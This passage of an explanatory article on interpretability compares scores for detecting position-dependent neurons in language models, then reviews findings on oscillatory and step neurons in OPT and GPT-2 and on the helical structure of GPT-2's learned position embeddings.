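Variance explained also helps to show how strict the 0.05 threshold is. If $V$ is computed with a neuron's value set to 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and its firing frequency stays fairly close to its average, then mutual information in nats is about half of $V$. A threshold of 0.05 then corresponds to roughly 10% of the on/off variance. For example, a neuron that fires on 34% of tokens in the first half of the input and 66% in the second has a mutual information of 0.052 and passes, although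 position explains only 10% of its variance. C fails even though position explains all of its variance.

### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$, measures how consistently a neuron's activation rises or falls with position. It is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the activations, meaning their places in sorted order, and the ranks of the positions. Equal activations share an average rank. The result is 1 if activation always rises with position, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no overall trend.

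*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* uses rank correlation ($\rho$) to look for position-tracking features among those that fire on more than a tenth of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Over 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each, it correlates a measure of each feature's strength at every token with the token's distance from the start of the input, from the last full stop, and from the last newline. It classes a feature as positional if $\rho$ is above 0.4 or below −0.4 for any of these distances, a cutoff that separates groups of outliers from the rest. The sign matters little, since such features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions.

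The researchers measured a feature's strength by projecting the residual stream onto the feature's direction, which is a plain dot product with no cutoff. They did not use the feature's activation because these sparse autoencoders set any activation below a learned cutoff to zero. They suspected that the direction encodes position even where the signal is too weak to pass the cutoff.

Rank correlation ($\rho$) suits this kind of search well. Nearly every sentence has a third token but few have a ninetieth, so a tuning curve would be very noisy at long distances from the last full stop. $\rho$ pools all the tokens and needs no average for each distance. It also has no upward bias in small samples, because chance is as likely to make it negative as positive.

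Rank correlation can miss a dependence on position that isn't a steady trend. A neuron that is off for the first half of the input and on for the second scores 0.87, but one that is on for the middle half and off at both ends scores 0, because the rise and the fall cancel. The score for A is −0.25 only because its range lies in the first half of the input.

Rank correlation does worse on waves. If a neuron's activation follows a sine wave, its $\rho$ is −0.75 divided by the number of waves over the whole input, so D, with four waves, scores −0.19. Shifting D's waves by a quarter of a wavelength would bring its score to 0, even though the neuron would depend on position exactly as much as before.

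A high $\rho$ therefore shows that position explains much of the variance in the ranks, but a low $\rho$ doesn't show that position explains little. For example, position explains at least 16% of this variance if $\rho$ is 0.4, but it may explain all of it even if $\rho$ is 0.

### The entropy of firing positions

Another measure, the entropy of a unit's firing positions, uses only the tokens on which the unit fires. If $q_k$ is the share of its firings at position $k$, the entropy is $-\sum_k q_k\log_2 q_k$. This is zero when every firing is at the same position, and it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 T$, when the firings are spread evenly over all $T$ positions.

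In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) uses this quantity to label features of a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The labels also depend on the entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires and the entropy of the tokens just before those. One feature is labelled positional because the entropy of its positions is below a threshold while its tokens vary widely, with an entropy of 6.32 bits, the same as 80 equally common tokens would have. Mendoza-Smith does not give the threshold and calls the labels heuristic.

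Mendoza-Smith describes this feature, whose examples include "Every" and "Buy", as firing at the start of sentences. But a feature that fired at the start of every sentence would fire throughout the input, so the low entropy suggests that this one fires mainly at the start of the text.

Because the tokens must be varied, the "import" neuron from the previous section, which fires on only one token, would not count as positional. None of the other scores has this requirement.

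Like the selectivity ratio, the entropy of positions makes neurons that fire in a narrow range look more positional. On inputs of 2,048 tokens the maximum is 11 bits. C has 3.3 bits, while A has 9, not far from the value for a neuron that fires at random. Rare firing also lowers the entropy. A feature that fires four times in the whole sample can't exceed 2 bits, wherever those firings fall.

Mutual information corrects for both problems by also counting the tokens on which the neuron is off. It equals

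$$I=\log T-f\,H_{\mathrm{on}}-(1-f)\,H_{\mathrm{off}},$$

where $H_{\mathrm{on}}$ and $H_{\mathrm{off}}$ are the entropies of the positions at which the neuron is on and off. For A this is $11-0.25\times 9-0.75\times 10.58$, or 0.81 bits, the same figure as before. A neuron that seldom fires has a small $f$, so even a very low $H_{\mathrm{on}}$ adds little to its score.

### Choosing a score

The table gives each score for the four toy neurons on inputs of 2,048 tokens, assuming unlimited data and using zero as the cutoff between on and off.

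| Neuron | Mutual information (nats) | Variance explained | Rank correlation | Entropy of firing positions (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: on at positions 513 to 1,024 | 0.56 | 100% | −0.25 | 9.0 |
| B: on for a random half of tokens | 0 | 0% | 0 | 11.0 |
| C: on at positions 1 to 10 | 0.031 | 100% | −0.12 | 3.3 |
| D: four waves on a high baseline | 0 | 100% | −0.19 | 11.0 |

Only variance explained leaves a wide gap between the three neurons that depend on position and the one that doesn't. A mutual information threshold of 0.05 selects only neuron A, and a rank correlation threshold of 0.4 selects none of them.

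The best measure depends on the purpose. Mutual information is the right measure of how much information a neuron's on/off state could give later layers about a token's position, and C's low score is correct in that sense. It also suits ReLU neurons whose activations vary a lot in size from token to token, for which variance explained can fall to a few percent. For GELU and gated neurons, whose activations are rarely exactly zero, variance explained avoids an arbitrary cutoff between on and off. Rank correlation is the easiest to estimate for a gradual drift or for distances from a sentence or line boundary, but a low value is not evidence that a neuron doesn't depend on position.

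Mutual information and variance explained come from the same table of activations, so computing both takes little more work than computing one, and comparing them is informative. High mutual information with low variance explained suggests that position switches the neuron on and the text sets how strongly it fires. Low mutual information with high variance explained suggests either a very narrow range, as in C, or a graded response that never crosses the cutoff, as in D.

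Neither mutual information nor variance explained depends on the order of the positions. A neuron that fires at the same 512 randomly scattered positions in every text has the same mutual information and variance explained as one that fires at the same 512 consecutive positions. A researcher still has to plot the tuning curve to tell a block of positions from scattered ones, or a single step from a series of waves.

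## What do positional neurons look like in trained language models?

A selectivity score measures how strongly a neuron depends on position, but not in what way. Voita and colleagues selected neurons by their mutual information with position, plotted how often each one fired at each position, and sorted them by the shape of the curve. They studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, using text from Wikipedia, DM Mathematics (computer-generated maths problems) and Codeparrot (Python code).

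### Four shapes

Some positional neurons are oscillatory, meaning they switch on and off repeatedly as position increases. The clearest cases fire on every token within certain ranges of positions and on none outside them, and the ranges are the same for encyclopedia articles, maths problems and code.

Other neurons don't oscillate, but they still fire in every text at some positions and in none at others. Most of these switch on or off only once, so they fire only before a certain position or only after it.

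A third group of neurons reaches only one extreme. For example, a neuron might never fire on the first thousand tokens, whatever the text, and then fire on some of the later ones depending on the text.

The remaining neurons depend strongly on position but have no range where the firing frequency stays at 0 or 1. Voita and colleagues say that these typically have the lowest mutual information with position. Four invented neurons, one of each shape, show why:

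| Shape | Example on a 2,048-token input | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillatory | Always fires in every second block of 256 positions, never in the others | 0.69 |
| Both extremes | Never fires on the first 1,024 tokens, always fires on the rest | 0.69 |
| One extreme | Never fires on the first 1,024 tokens, fires in 60% of texts at each later position | 0.27 |
| Other | Firing frequency climbs steadily from 20% at the first token to 80% at the last | 0.06 |

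The last neuron barely passes the cutoff of 0.05, although it is four times as likely to fire at the end of the input as at the start.

Voita and colleagues also divide each group into strong and weak neurons. For the first three shapes, a strong neuron's frequency equals 0 or 1 in the relevant ranges, while a weak neuron's only comes close. For the last shape, a strong neuron's frequency at one position predicts its frequency at neighboring positions, so its curve is thin and smooth, while a weak neuron's curve is thick and jagged. Some jaggedness is unavoidable with 500 texts. A neuron that fires half the time will have estimates that vary by about 0.02 from one position to the next, even if its true frequency is constant. Likewise, a neuron that fires at token 400 in all 500 texts could still fail to fire there in up to about 0.6% of texts in general.

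### A team of ten neurons

A single oscillatory neuron gives little information about a token's position, because it fires in many separate ranges. Several together can be much more informative. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten strong oscillatory neurons among its 3,072. Voita and colleagues plotted the ranges where each one fires and found that the ten patterns were similar except for a shift along the input. The shifts were so regular that together the ten neurons covered all the positions, with none redundant.

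As a smaller, hypothetical example, suppose that three neurons each fire for 300 tokens, stay off for 300, and repeat. Neuron 1 starts firing at position 1, neuron 2 at position 201 and neuron 3 at position 401. Neuron 3 also fires for the first 100 tokens, which are the end of its previous firing range.

| Positions | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | on | off | on |
| 101–200 | on | off | off |
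| 201–300 | on | on | off |
| 301–400 | off | on | off |
| 401–500 | off | on | on |
| 501–600 | off | off | on |

Each block of 100 positions has its own combination of active neurons. Neuron 1 alone would narrow a token's position down to half of the 600, and all three together narrow it down to a sixth. If the ranges didn't overlap and the neurons fired one after another for 200 tokens each, they would separate only three blocks of 200. Each range has two ends, and each end can mark a new boundary, so ten neurons can divide a wave into up to 20 blocks.

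No neuron in this team is redundant either. Without neuron 2, for example, positions 101–200 would look the same as 201–300, positions 401–500 would look the same as 501–600, and no neuron would fire from 301 to 400.

The pattern starts again at position 601, so these three neurons can't distinguish token 50 from token 650. A step neuron that fires only after position 600 solves this for an input of 1,200 tokens. If neurons 1 and 2 and the step neuron are on and neuron 3 is off, the token must be between 801 and 900. A ReLU neuron in a later layer could detect this combination. If each of the four has an activation of 1 when it is on, the later neuron needs an input of

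$$n_1 + n_2 - n_3 + s - 2.5,$$

where $s$ is the step neuron's activation. This is 0.5 for positions 801 to 900 and negative everywhere else.

Voita and colleagues found many step neurons alongside the oscillatory ones in the small OPT models, and concluded that a model with both can determine a token's absolute position rather accurately. Their plots show that this information is available, but not that later layers use it.

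### What changes with model size

Oscillatory neurons are the most common positional type in OPT models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters. Larger models have none, and their positional neurons have simpler shapes. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, the share of neurons that reach both extremes falls, and the share that reach only one rises.

All of these models use learned absolute position embeddings, so a difference in how they receive position can't explain the trend. Voita and colleagues suggest that small models encode absolute position more accurately, while larger ones probably rely on something more meaningful. They connect this with Kazemnejad and colleagues' finding that absolute position embeddings make it harder for models to generalize to longer inputs in reasoning tasks.

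The trend could also arise because the cutoff applies to one neuron at a time, and a larger model can spread the same information over many more neurons. A single layer of the 66-billion-parameter model has 36,864 neurons, as many as all twelve layers of the smallest model combined. If 400 neurons in such a layer each fired on 45% of tokens in the first half of the input and 55% in the second, each would have a mutual information of 0.005 nats, a tenth of the cutoff, and none would count as positional. Yet if they fired independently of one another, the number of them active on each token would be enough to identify the correct half of the input for about 98% of tokens.

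Voita and colleagues found that sharply tuned oscillatory neurons disappear with scale in OPT, but they didn't test whether the larger models still represent position just as accurately in a less visible form. A researcher could test this by training a small model, called a probe, to predict position from a whole layer of neurons at once, and comparing its accuracy across the model sizes.

### What changes with depth

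In OPT models, the number of positional neurons rises and falls in two stages, once within roughly the first third of the layers and again over the remaining two thirds. In the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, neurons that reach both extremes dominate the first stage and oscillatory neurons dominate the second. In the models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, neurons that reach both extremes become less important in the second stage.

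The first stage occurs in the early layers, and in some of these layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never fired on a sample of over 20 million tokens. Many of the rest detect particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. Voita and colleagues therefore hypothesize that early layers use position locally, to detect shallow patterns such as these sequences, and that later layers use it over longer stretches of text to help encode meaning. The evidence for this is only that positional neurons and these detectors occur in the same layers, which doesn't show that the detectors use the positional neurons.

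Positional patterns are also weaker in the second stage than in the first. Voita and colleagues explain this using earlier work by Voita, Sennrich and Titov, who argued that a model's training objective determines which information its layers gain and lose. A language model must ultimately predict the next token, and the exact position of the current token is of little use for most predictions, so one would expect information about position to fade through the layers.

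Later work on encoders, a different kind of model that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in hidden words, fits this account. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) reports on probes trained to predict a token's position from each layer. With absolute position embeddings, the probe explained 99% of the variation in position in the first layers, still more than 80% in the second-to-last layer, and less than 35% in the last. The paper attributes this final drop at least partly to the fill-in-the-word objective. With rotary embeddings, the probe explained at most 32% in any layer.

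The OPT model with 350 million parameters is an exception to most of what Voita and colleagues found. It has positional neurons, but it has no dead neurons, and its neurons don't specialize in a few tokens as they do in the other sizes. This is probably because it applies layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream, after the attention and MLP layers, while the other OPT models apply it before them. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, since nobody trained a second 350-million-parameter model with the usual order, but it suggests that findings from one model may not hold for another of similar size.

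### Position neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues found positional neurons in GPT-2 while studying whether separately trained models end up with the same neurons. They ran five small and five medium models on 100 million tokens. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. For each neuron in one model, they looked for the neuron in each of the other four models of that size whose activations correlated most closely with its own.

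With tens of thousands of candidates, some pairs will correlate fairly well by chance. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after replacing each of the other model's neurons with a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. They counted a neuron as universal if its average correlation with its best matches exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a medium-sized model met this threshold.

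Some of these universal neurons respond to absolute position. Gurnee and colleagues identified them with the same mutual information score as the OPT study and found them mostly in the first three layers. Their activation patterns across positions vary in shape. Some are sinusoidal, similar to those of OPT's oscillatory neurons but changing gradually instead of switching on and off.

Universality is quite a demanding condition for a wave-shaped neuron. Two sine waves with the same wavelength have a correlation of 1 if they line up, 0.5 if one is shifted by a sixth of a wavelength, and 0 if it is shifted by a quarter. A universal wave-shaped neuron must therefore have partners in the other models whose waves are typically within a sixth of a wavelength of its own. But if each model has a set of neurons with evenly spaced shifts, like the ten in OPT, any wave would have a close match in another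 model even if the shifts differed randomly between models. We therefore can't tell from the correlations whether training leads every model to the same waves.

Text length is another limitation. Gurnee and colleagues computed their correlations on texts of 512 tokens, half of GPT-2's maximum. If they used the same texts to look for positional neurons, they would have missed any that fire only after the 512th token.

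They also point out a puzzle. GPT-2's position vectors are learned, so training can set them to anything. A positional neuron whose activation at position $k$ is $g(k)$ adds $g(k)\,w_{out}$ to the residual stream, where $w_{out}$ is the neuron's column of output weights. Training could have added the same quantity to the position vector instead:

$$p_k' = p_k + g(k)\,w_{out}.$$

Later layers would then receive the same signal, without the variation between texts that a neuron introduces. So why does the model use neurons to compute something it could have looked up?

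Gurnee and colleagues raise the same question about neurons that detect single words, which also seem to duplicate a lookup table. They suggest that token embeddings don't have room for all the information the model needs about a word, and that these neurons act as an extension. This explanation is less convincing for position, because a position vector has only one use, whereas GPT-2 uses each token vector both to represent an input token and to score that token as a possible next one.

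Timing is a better candidate explanation. Everything in the position vector reaches the first attention layer, whereas a neuron in the first MLP layer adds its output afterwards. Unlike the position table, the neuron can therefore provide a signal that is useful to the second block without disturbing attention in the first.

Another candidate is weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Gurnee and colleagues mention it as a possible reason why GPT-2 has so many near-duplicate neurons. A single weight that produces a signal of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two weights that each produce half of the signal add ¼ + ¼, or ½. Weight decay would likewise favor splitting a positional signal between the table and some neurons, provided that the penalty also applies to the table. There is no direct evidence for either candidate. A researcher could test the first by training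 a GPT-2 that adds a second table of position vectors after the first attention layer, and checking whether it has fewer positional neurons.

### Do newer models have them?

Both studies are about older models, GPT-2 from 2019 and OPT from 2022, which lack the rotary embeddings and gated neurons of newer open models such as Llama and Qwen. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the OPT survey of positional neurons' shapes, sizes and layers in one of these newer models. Gurnee and colleagues included one small model with rotary embeddings, Pythia-160M, in their search for universal neurons, but the positional neurons they show come from GPT-2.

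The closest replication, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), followed five small GPT-2 models through training and found that the share of universal neurons grew from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000. At each of these stages, setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero in the first layer disturbed the model's predictions far more than doing so in any deeper layer. Universal neurons include positional neurons as well as neurons that detect single words, and the study didn't separate the two.

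For rotary models, the most relevant evidence is about attention. Rotary embeddings encode only the distance between two tokens, so absolute position should have no further effect on attention. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) tested this in Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B, three model families from 2024 or earlier. For each attention head, they first predicted attention from distance alone, then measured how much adding the two tokens' absolute positions improved the prediction.

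The improvement was real but mostly small. For the most position-dependent head, absolute position explained a further 5% of the variation in Llama, 11% in Qwen and 24% in Mistral. In Llama the average was about 1%, and it was the same on random tokens as on ordinary text, so the effect doesn't come from the way documents tend to begin. The effect was strongest for the first five tokens of the input, fell to about a quarter of that for the next seven, halved again by token 25 and was small from then on.

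If position affects MLP neurons in these models the way it affects attention heads, we would expect some neurons to single out the first few tokens, and few or none to divide thousands of positions into regular ranges. But this is an inference from attention heads, and the method was not suited to finding waves, because Ruscio and colleagues added absolute position to their prediction as a straight-line trend. A straight line largely misses a response that rises and falls several times, for the same reason that rank correlation does. Their texts were also only 256 tokens long.

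*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models use absolute position to recall relationships between people. A model might store a sentence such as "Alice has daughter Beth" by attaching a position code to each word, then use the codes to work out who is whose daughter. If so, swapping the codes of the two names should make the model answer that Beth has a daughter called Alice. When the researchers swapped the positional information that the rotary embeddings supply, the models' responses hardly changed, so the models probably don't need those codes to recall such relationships. Some of their neurons could still follow position for other purposes, such as tracking how much text has gone by.

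## Why do some neurons respond to position in waves?

The waves in GPT-2's and OPT's positional neurons may come from the learned position vectors, because each neuron's input includes a weighted sum of the position vector's components. If these vectors follow a winding path as position increases, most such sums will rise and fall.

### The helix in GPT-2's position vectors

GPT-2 small has 1,024 position vectors of 768 numbers each. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. When researchers plot the vectors along the first three directions, successive positions trace a helix, like a stretched spring. These three directions account for about 90% of the variation between the vectors. Each turn of the helix spans a few hundred positions. Separately trained GPT-2 models have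 helices with different numbers of turns, and in GPT-2 XL the shape is much less clear.

The first and last positions don't fit the curve. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the model was probably never trained to predict a 1,025th token, so the last position vector would have changed little from its initial value.

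A PCA plot is weaker evidence of a wave than it looks, because PCA tends to produce waves from any smooth path. For example, a long random walk in a high-dimensional space has no period, yet its first principal component traces half a cosine wave and its second traces a full one. A better test is to measure how the similarity between two position vectors changes as the positions get further apart. On a random walk, similarity tends to fall with distance, but on a helix it falls and then rises again as the distance approaches a full turn.

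Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, ran this test on GPT-2. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair of position vectors (the dot product after scaling both to length 1) and averaged it by distance. The average oscillates smoothly with distance in GPT-2 models of all sizes. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*, a blog post about a much smaller model, also describes a helix, with dot products that first fall with distance and then oscillate. That model has no MLP layers, so a helix can arise without MLP neurons to read it.

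The position vectors also use few dimensions. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) compares how many directions capture most of the table in several models. GPT-2's table takes far fewer than that of the encoder BERT, and fewer than that of BERT's relative RoBERTa. The paper suggests that encoders store other information in their position vectors along with position.

GPT-2's token vectors mostly lie outside these dimensions. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found that the cosine similarity between a token vector and a position vector is at most 0.15, where 0 means perpendicular. The maximum comes from a "glitch token", a vocabulary entry on which the model behaves oddly. Because token and position vectors are nearly perpendicular, a neuron can follow position alone.

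### From a helix to a wave

Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be perpendicular directions of length 1, with the helix circling in the plane of the first two and advancing along the third. The vector for position $k$ is then approximately

$$p_k \approx a\cos(\omega k)\,u_1 + a\sin(\omega k)\,u_2 + c\,k\,u_3,$$

where $a$ is the radius, $c$ is the advance per token, and $\omega = 2\pi/P$ for a helix that completes one turn every $P$ positions. A constant offset would only change the neuron's bias, so the formula leaves it out.

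A neuron with input weights $w$ and bias $b$ takes the dot product of $w$ with this vector. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the components of $w$ along the three directions, the positional part of its input is

$$w\cdot p_k + b = a\,(w_1\cos\omega k + w_2\sin\omega k) + c\,w_3\,k + b.$$

A cosine and a sine of the same frequency always add up to a single shifted cosine, so this simplifies to

$$z_k = A\cos(\omega k - \varphi) + s\,k + b,\qquad A = a\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2},\quad s = c\,w_3,$$

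where the phase $\varphi$ is the angle of the point $(w_1, w_2)$. The neuron's input is a wave plus a slope plus a constant. Neurons that read the same helix all have the same period, and can differ only in the size of the wave, its phase, the slope and the bias.

The nonlinearity then cuts off part of the wave. Suppose the period is 400 tokens, the slope is zero, and the bias is $-A/2$, so that a ReLU neuron fires only when the cosine is above one half. The cosine is above one half for 120 of every 360 degrees, so the neuron fires for about 133 positions in each cycle. With a bias of zero it would fire for 200, and with a bias of $+A/2$ for about 267.

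Changing the phase shifts the firing ranges without changing their length. Three such neurons, with phases 120 degrees apart, take turns over a 1,024-token input (counting positions from 0):

| Phase | First cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0–66 | 334–466 | 734–866 |
| 120° | 67–199 | 467–599 | 867–999 |
| 240° | 200–333 | 600–733 | 1,000–1,023 |

The neuron with phase 0 peaks at positions 0, 400 and 800, so the start of the input cuts its first range in half. With a bias of zero, each of the three neurons would fire for half of the cycle and their ranges would overlap. The ten shifted oscillatory neurons in OPT-125M's second layer look like a larger version of this arrangement. Two input weights are enough to set a neuron's phase, so training could easily spread neurons around the circle.

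The slope makes the neuron respond differently from one cycle to the next. Take a neuron with $A = 1$, a bias of −1.2 and a slope of 0.001 per token. At the first peak its input is $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$, so it doesn't fire in the first cycle. By position 400 the slope has added 0.4, which brings the input to 0.2, and at position 800 the input is 0.6. The neuron fires from position 364 to 445 in the second cycle and from 732 to 879 in the third. A neuron with no weight in the plane of the circle, so that $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, has only the slope and the bias, so it switches on or off once and stays that way. The same helix could therefore produce both the oscillatory neurons and the step neurons that Voita and colleagues found in the smaller OPT models.

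Some of the contrast between OPT's on/off ranges and GPT-2's gradual waves may arise because the plots show firing frequency for OPT and mean activation for GPT-2. In the example with a bias of $-A/2$, the neuron's firing frequency jumps from 0 to 1 and back, while its activation rises smoothly from 0 to $A/2$ and falls again. GPT-2's GELU activation function also bends gradually where OPT's ReLU has a sharp corner.

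A neuron's firing ranges have gradual edges because its input also contains $w\cdot t$, the contribution of the token vector, which varies from text to text. If this contribution is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $A/10$, the firing frequency at the edge of a range in the same example climbs from 2% to 98% over about 30 positions. If the standard deviation is instead $A$, the neuron fires on 69% of tokens at the peak of the wave and 7% at the trough, and its firing frequency doesn't reach 0% or 100% at any position. So one mechanism could produce both sharply and loosely tuned neurons, depending on how much their input weights overlap with the token directions.

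Few neurons seem to get position information this way. In GPT-2 small, the input weights of the first MLP layer as a whole barely overlap with the main position directions, which fits the finding that positional neurons are a small minority.

### The curve in later layers

The derivation applies most directly to the first MLP layer, though even there attention has already added to the residual stream. Applying it to later layers requires knowing how the model represents position after earlier layers have processed the input.

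Song and Zhong provide the tool. The split into averages that an earlier section applied to a single neuron's activation also works for the whole residual stream vector at one layer:

$$h_{i,k} = \mu + q_k + c_i + r_{i,k}.$$

Here $h_{i,k}$ is the vector for the token at position $k$ of text $i$. The terms on the right are again the overall average, the position part, the text part and the remainder, but each is now a vector. In GPT-2, the vectors $q_k$ trace smooth spirals through the layers and are nearly perpendicular to the text averages $c_i$.

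By construction, $c_i$ and $r_{i,k}$ average to zero over texts at every position. If we ignore the rescaling before each MLP layer, a neuron's average input at position $k$ is therefore exactly $w\cdot(\mu + q_k) + b$, a linear read-out of the spiral. In a given text, the text part $c_i$ shifts the neuron's threshold for the whole document. In the earlier example, a document that raised the input by $A/2$ would widen the firing range from 133 to 200 positions per cycle. The remainder $r_{i,k}$ makes the neuron's input fluctuate from token to token.

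The attention and MLP layers reshape the position table's helix, so a neuron's tuning in a later layer can't be predicted from the table alone. Feeding GPT-2 small a single word repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average vector leaves almost nothing but position. A few layers in, the result is still a helix in nearly the same three dimensions as the table's (the angles between the two subspaces are about 10 degrees or less), but it follows a different curve within them.

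Position also occupies more than three dimensions in GPT-2. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) applies PCA to the model's intermediate states, after scaling them to length 1 and averaging them over texts and layers. All 15 pairings of the first six components show a clear pattern over position. Extra dimensions would let neurons combine waves of different frequencies, so their responses to position could have more complicated shapes than the three-dimensional formula allows.

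Song and Zhong also prove a theorem about when such curves arise. If the dot product of $q_j$ and $q_k$ changes smoothly as $j$ and $k$ change, a small number of low-frequency waves can approximate the whole set of vectors. This theorem underlies the warning about PCA plots. It also implies that a neuron's read-out can be a slow wave even if the position vectors don't form a tidy helix, as long as they change smoothly.

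### Oscillatory neurons without a periodic table

If the helix causes the waves, models without a helix shouldn't have wave-shaped neurons. Luo and Love's measurements make it possible to check this in GPT-2, OPT, Galactica (which Meta trained on academic papers), and CodeParrot (a GPT-2-style model trained on Python code).

| Model | Similarity of position vectors as distance grows | Wave-shaped neurons |
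|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Oscillates | Yes, in small and medium |
| OPT-125M | Mainly decays | Yes, ten strong ones in the second layer alone |
| OPT-350M | Oscillates much as in GPT-2 | Has positional neurons |
| OPT-1.3B and 2.7B | Mainly decays | Yes, mostly in later layers |
| Galactica 125M and 1.3B | Oscillates | Unknown |
| Galactica 6.7B | Close to a steady decline | Unknown |
| CodeParrot 110M | Oscillates, in a different pattern from GPT-2 | Unknown |

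The OPT rows contradict the simple version of the explanation. OPT-125M has some of the clearest oscillatory neurons plotted so far, but its position embedding table lacks GPT-2's periodic pattern. The same is true of the 1.3- and 2.7-billion-parameter OPT models.

There are at least three ways to reconcile the two findings. The first is that the similarity test can miss waves. The original transformer's sinusoidal embeddings consist entirely of waves, yet the similarity between them mainly decays with distance, because the contributions of the many wavelengths add up at short distances and cancel at long ones. OPT-125M's table could also contain several waves of different periods, and the ten neurons could read only one of them. Luo and Love judged the patterns from plots, and they describe the smallest and the larger OPT models as having decay with oscillations, so some weaker periodic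 structure may be present.

The waves may also arise inside the model. The ten neurons are in the second layer, so their input already includes the output of the first layer's attention and MLP neurons. A few step neurons in the first layer would be enough to produce a wave. For example, three that turn on at positions 200, 400 and 600, with output weights of +1, −1 and +1, would together add a signal to the residual stream that is on from 200 to 400 and again from 600. A second-layer neuron could read that signal directly.

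Even in GPT-2, the helix may have little to do with the neurons, and both may result from some common pressure in training. Luo and Love examined only embeddings, and Voita and colleagues examined only neurons, so neither study can settle this. The most direct check would use only the model's weights, multiplying the input weights of the ten neurons by OPT-125M's 2,048 position vectors and plotting the result. If the ten curves are waves with the right shifts, the table is the source, whatever its average similarity looks like. If they are flat, the first block must create the waves. Until someone does this, the derivation from the helix is a good explanation of how GPT-2's neurons could develop waves, but it is unconfirmed for OPT.

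### Why would training produce a helix?

Luo and Love consider it unlikely that the waves come from hierarchical structure in text, such as typical lengths of sentences and paragraphs. If they did, models trained on similar data should share a period, but the peaks and troughs don't line up across model sizes and architectures. The training data clearly has some effect, though. When Luo and Love tested a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters trained only on neuroscience articles, its similarity declined weakly over about 450 tokens, dipped below zero and came back to zero, without the repeated waves of the original.

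One hypothesis is that a helix makes relative position easy to compute. Many patterns in language depend on how far apart two tokens are, and attention has to find, say, the token three places back from wherever it is. On a helix, moving $d$ tokens forward always means the same rotation and the same step along the axis:

$$p_{k+d} = R_d\,p_k + c\,d\,u_3,$$

where $R_d$ turns the plane of the circle by $\omega d$ radians. A single set of attention weights could apply this rotation and work at every position. The blog post on the two-layer model proposes this reason, and its evidence that the helix arises in a model with only attention layers fits. A straight line would allow the same trick, though, with a shift in place of a rotation.

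Encoding position along a straight line works poorly with layer normalization (LayerNorm), which divides each vector by a measure of its length. Suppose a token vector has length 4 and is perpendicular to the position vector added to it. If the position vector always has length 3, the sum always has length 5, and LayerNorm scales the token vector by the same amount at every position. If the position vector instead grew from 0 to 6 along a line, the length of the sum would grow from 4 to 7.2. The token's share of the normalized vector would then shrink by 45% between the start and end of the input, so every later layer would receive a weaker token signal at later positions.

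Gibson found that position vectors in GPT-2 small, medium and large have fairly stable lengths after the first 100 positions, and suggests that this limits the mixing of position and content. Kamoda and colleagues also found that the variance of GPT-2 small's position vectors is nearly constant across positions, apart from a very high value at the first position and a low one at the last. In the example above, even a similarity of 0.15 between the token and position vectors would increase the length of their sum only from 5 to about 5.35.

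The bounded length of position vectors also explains why their path would have to bend. If neighboring vectors must be some distance $\delta$ apart for the model to distinguish them, a straight line of 1,024 positions extends about 512$\delta$ either side of its middle, while a circle with 400 positions per turn has a radius of only about 64$\delta$. Because the circle repeats, the path must also drift slowly in a third direction to keep the turns apart, which makes it a helix.

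These arguments make a helix plausible after the fact, but they can't fully explain it, because they apply equally well to OPT-125M, which has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but learned a different kind of table. Halvdansson reports another exception in *What do learned positional embeddings look like?* (2025). He trained an 89-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories, and its position vectors varied continuously with position but looked quite unlike sinusoids. However, the inputs were only 256 tokens long, so a wave with GPT-2's period would not have completed a cycle.

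These models may all share a preference for nearby tokens, which only requires that close positions have similar vectors. Kamoda and colleagues show how GPT-2 small gets this preference in its first attention layer. They use the model's weights to split each attention score into six terms, two of which depend only on position. One rises almost linearly toward the current token, and the other is a wave that peaks near the current token and again farther back. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores to compute attention weights, which almost entirely suppresses the wave. For instance, if the linear term rose by 0.02 per token, a peak 400 tokens back would score 8 points lower than the nearest peak and receive about 1/3,000 of its weight.

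For this layer, then, the distant crests are harmless, so there would have been little training pressure to remove them. The waves in GPT-2's neurons could be a side effect of a position table that mainly keeps nearby positions similar. Luo and Love leave open whether the oscillations are useful, but mention that they may help a model distinguish positions that are far apart.

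## How do models without absolute position embeddings come to have positional neurons?

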